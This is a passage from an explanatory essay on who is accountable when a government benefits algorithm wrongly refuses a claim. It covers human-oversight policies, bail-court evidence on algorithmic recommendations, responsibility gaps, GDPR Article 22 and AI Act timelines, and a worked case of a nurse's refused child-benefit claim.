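A benefits agency is a much easier case because the claimant knows which agency refused her, and a court can order it to pay. This makes the third premise the weakest. A forum does not need a single culprit, since it can make the agency repair the harm and can then ask the designer, the manager and the reviewer about their own parts in it.

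All three arguments can be right about the same office because they concern different parts of accountability. Referring a case identifies a person who can be held accountable, but that person may face the consequences alone while the people who could explain the system never have to do so.

### Relying on human oversight

Governments often present human oversight as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

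According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green would replace the policies with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and could not use it until the justification had passed a public, democratic review.

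That would put questions to the people who control the design. But accountability in Bovens's sense applies to conduct after the fact, so someone would still have to answer for an approved system's wrong decision.

Later evidence on Green's first flaw is more mixed. In Grimon and Mills's experiment, Colorado child protection teams given an algorithm's score did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone, and perhaps slightly better. The second flaw is serious in a deferral system even if the reviewers are excellent, because an agency could defend its 180 automated errors by pointing to its five reviewers, who never saw those claims.

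Chiodo and colleagues sort human involvement by what the person can change. They picture a program that sometimes pauses for a person to answer a question, and they call the question real only if different answers can lead to different results. In "trivial monitoring", the person answers no real questions and can only stop the program or let it finish. In "endpoint action", the person answers one real question at the end, and the answer is the decision. In "involved interaction", the person answers several, and the program does further work between them. An automated claim involves no person. A referred claim is normally an endpoint action, but it becomes trivial monitoring if the reviewer can only accept the proposal or halt it.

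They favour involved interaction because each question shows the person something about how the program is working. But they argue that this has an unavoidable drawback, since the more the person and the program build on each other's work, the harder it is to tell whose contribution led to the result. Suppose a program asks a reviewer whether a school record is reliable, whether weekend stays count, and whether a grandmother is the main carer, and then refuses the claim. The reviewer will understand the refusal better than if she had seen only a finished proposal, but it may be unclear which of her answers mattered.

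"Unavoidable" seems too strong for a simple benefits program. The agency can rerun the claim, changing one answer at a time, to see which changes alter the result. This gets difficult only if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the reviewer would then have to answer new questions.

### How people decide when they may have to answer for it

People who expect to explain a decision may make it more carefully. Evidence from American bail courts suggests that they may also choose whatever is easiest to defend.

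*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a policy change in Kentucky. Judges could already see whether a tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. The ratings stayed the same, so judges who used the tool only for its predictions had no reason to decide differently.

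Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less costly for the judge. In a simplified version of the model, a judge does not require money bail if

p × m < d

where p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or get arrested again, m is what that would cost the judge, and d is the cost the judge attaches to keeping someone in jail. If m is 100 and d is 20, the judge is lenient towards anyone whose risk is below 20%. A recommendation to be lenient means that whoever designed it shares the blame if things go wrong. If this lowers m to 80, the limit rises to 25%, although the judge has learned nothing new about any defendant.

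After the change, lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom judges received no such recommendation. Part of this rise came from judges who had previously ignored the ratings, because the new policy also required them to consider the ratings. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, those just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low rating can have added very little to what the judge already knew.

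These results are consistent with judges using recommendations to protect themselves from blame, but they do not prove it. Judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the court system wanted. Either way, a reviewer who sees "refuse" on her screen may refuse more claims for reasons unrelated to the claimants.

More scrutiny does not necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

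A likely reason is that voters hear about crimes by people a judge released but cannot see which detained defendants would have committed no crimes if released. The forums that scrutinize a benefits agency may each be one-sided too. Newspapers write about fraudulent payments, while a tribunal hears mainly from people whose claims the agency refused. Reviewers would have less reason to decide defensively if one body examined samples of both payments and refusals.

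A person's sense of responsibility also depends on having a real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever people did.

People with a single available action felt less responsible than everyone else. There was no significant difference among those who had two, four or six. The people with one action could also have rejected it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Their loss of responsibility did not reappear elsewhere, since they held the developer no more responsible than the other groups did. (The paper is inconsistent about whether views of the AI system's own responsibility changed.)

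The group with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI system always left the right action available until the last emergency. Yet this group felt least responsible for them. Faas and colleagues warn designers not to solve this by offering fake choices. The participants had no expertise and nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is not the same as being accountable. Still, a reviewer whose only practical option is to approve may well stop thinking of the decision as hers.

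### Responsibility gaps that may be tolerable

In his 2022 paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that it can be good if nobody is fully responsible for what a machine does. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explains the paper in a review for the online law journal Jotwell.

Danaher starts from tragic choices, in which there are strong moral reasons on each side. Choosing between two households that need the same transitional housing place is an example. People can pretend that such a choice is easy, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the strain. Danaher thinks each response is sometimes best. Someone who takes full responsibility may suffer for it and become a scapegoat, while handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. Handing it to a machine could reduce the burden. If the machine would choose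 equally well, Danaher thinks it may be worth accepting that nobody is fully responsible for the result. Crootof mentions Danaher's example of content moderators, who look at disturbing posts all day so that other people don't have to.

Deferral does the opposite, since it automates the easy choices and leaves the tragic ones to people. In the error example, a caseworker used to decide about 20 difficult claims a year, and a reviewer now decides 200. An agency that takes Danaher's argument seriously should count the strain on reviewers as a drawback of referral.

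His list of five gaps is also useful for automated cases. After a harm, there may be nobody to explain it, take the blame, pay compensation, make sure such harm is avoided, or accept responsibility voluntarily. If the designers took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame for some of the 180 automated errors, and the agency can accept that gap. It should still explain the decisions, pay what it owes and correct the system. Danaher supports only careful delegation, and he discusses the worry that organisations would use it to evade liability.

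### What European law requires

Two European laws apply to these systems, and legislators have been revising both. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. For a benefits agency, the relevant exception is usually a law that authorises the automated decision and includes safeguards for the people affected.

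An agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve the computer's decisions. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A person at the bank formally decided on each loan, but the court treated the score as an automated decision where the bank relied on it heavily. Article 22 could also apply to a benefits agency whose reviewers approve nearly all of the computer's decisions.

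The European Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still the law.

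Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. These duties would have applied from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for systems of this kind.

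A benefits agency already has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, while the AI Act's oversight duties are a year away. A program that only follows rules written by people, like the one for Dutch child benefit, may not count as AI under the Act, but Article 22 still covers it. Both laws sensibly place these duties on organisations, but each agency must decide who inside it has to explain a particular refusal.

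### Whether some people are owed a human decision

Some philosophers think certain decisions should come from a person even if a machine would reach the same answer. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), bases this on respect for the person concerned. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in certain roles, such as judges and doctors, have duties of care towards the particular people they decide about.
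2. When a decision could change someone's life, those duties require a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for that person and takes responsibility for the choice. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system cannot do this, however accurate it is.
4. Therefore, handing such a decision to an AI system fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka's examples include a life sentence and a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Removing a child from her parents surely belongs with them, while a routine child benefit payment does not. Susienka also argues that people who hand over such decisions diminish their own dignity, because they stop exercising moral judgment.

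The second premise is hard for people to satisfy, as well as machines. A reviewer who approves 40 proposals in an afternoon does not appreciate what is at stake for anyone, so a right to a human decision is worth little unless it includes enough of the reviewer's time to consider the case.

Accuracy is a harder problem for a right to a human decision. Suppose that on some grave type of decision the system is wrong in 5% of cases and people are wrong in 15%. If people decided 1,000 cases instead of the system, 100 more claimants would get a wrong decision. Susienka may be right that something is lost when a machine decides, but many claimants would accept that loss for a better chance of a correct decision. This is a reason to let claimants choose whether to insist on a human decision.

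Susienka claims the right only for some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. Other scholars disagree about how far the right should extend. Susienka counts the legal scholar Aziz Huq among its advocates, but Green cites Huq's work from the same year to support the view that a general right might be unwise. Green does accept that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. Many of the claims that a good deferral rule would refer are of this kind.

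### One wrong refusal, automated and then referred

The nurse on night shifts, whose daughter sleeps at home once a week, pays for everything and makes all the decisions about the girl's upbringing. The agency refuses the nurse's claim under its two-night rule, but that rule is only the agency's interpretation of the law, which requires that a child belong to the claimant's household. A tribunal later rules that the girl does belong to the nurse's household.

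Four parties have duties here. The rule-setter decides how the agency interprets the law, which claims must go to a person, and what powers that person has. The system owner, a named official, runs the software and the review office and is therefore accountable for the form's questions and the reviewers' time. The reviewer decides referred claims, and the appeal body reconsiders decisions when someone objects.

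In the first case, the agency lets the system refuse claims alone when its confidence is high, so no reviewer is accountable for the refusal. The nurse appeals, and the appeal body asks the system owner which rule and which data led to the refusal. The system owner has to be able to answer. The Dutch agencies might have found this difficult because their decision rules were untraceable. After the ruling, the system owner searches for similar refusals and finds, say, 60 other parents. The rule-setter has to explain to the minister, and if necessary to parliament, why the agency chose two nights and why nobody needed to look at such refusals.

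If the system refers the claim with a proposal to refuse it and a reviewer agrees, she has to explain her decision, but only as far as she could have decided differently. If she had half an hour and the power to depart from the two-night rule but never phoned the nurse, the mistake is largely hers. Training or a closer check of her next decisions would be a reasonable consequence. If she had only seven minutes, the system owner should explain why nobody phoned. If she phoned and reported that the rule was giving wrong results, but had no power to depart from it, she did her job and the rule-setter has to answer for the refusal.

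| | If the system refused alone | If a reviewer refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter | Explains the two-night rule and why no person had to see the refusal | Explains the two-night rule and whether reviewers could depart from it |
| System owner | Explains how the system reached the refusal, and finds similar ones | Explains what the reviewer saw and how long she had, and finds similar refusals |
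| Reviewer | Has nothing to explain | Explains what she asked and why she refused |
| Appeal body | Decides the claim afresh and reports the faulty rule | Does the same, without assuming that the reviewer must have been right |

The rule-setter has the same duty to explain the two-night rule in both columns. If an agency ended its inquiry once it had identified the reviewer, the rule would stay in place and the other 60 parents would get nothing.

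The rule-setter and the system owner both have an interest in treating the nurse's claim as an isolated mistake. The agency should therefore also appoint an independent overseer of the kind Thompson proposes, who sees every successful appeal and can require the rule-setter to reply. Before the system decides its first claim, the agency should write down each of these duties and the name of the person responsible, and it should update the names when people leave. The agency owes the nurse her money in either case, and should pay her before it works out whose mistake it was.
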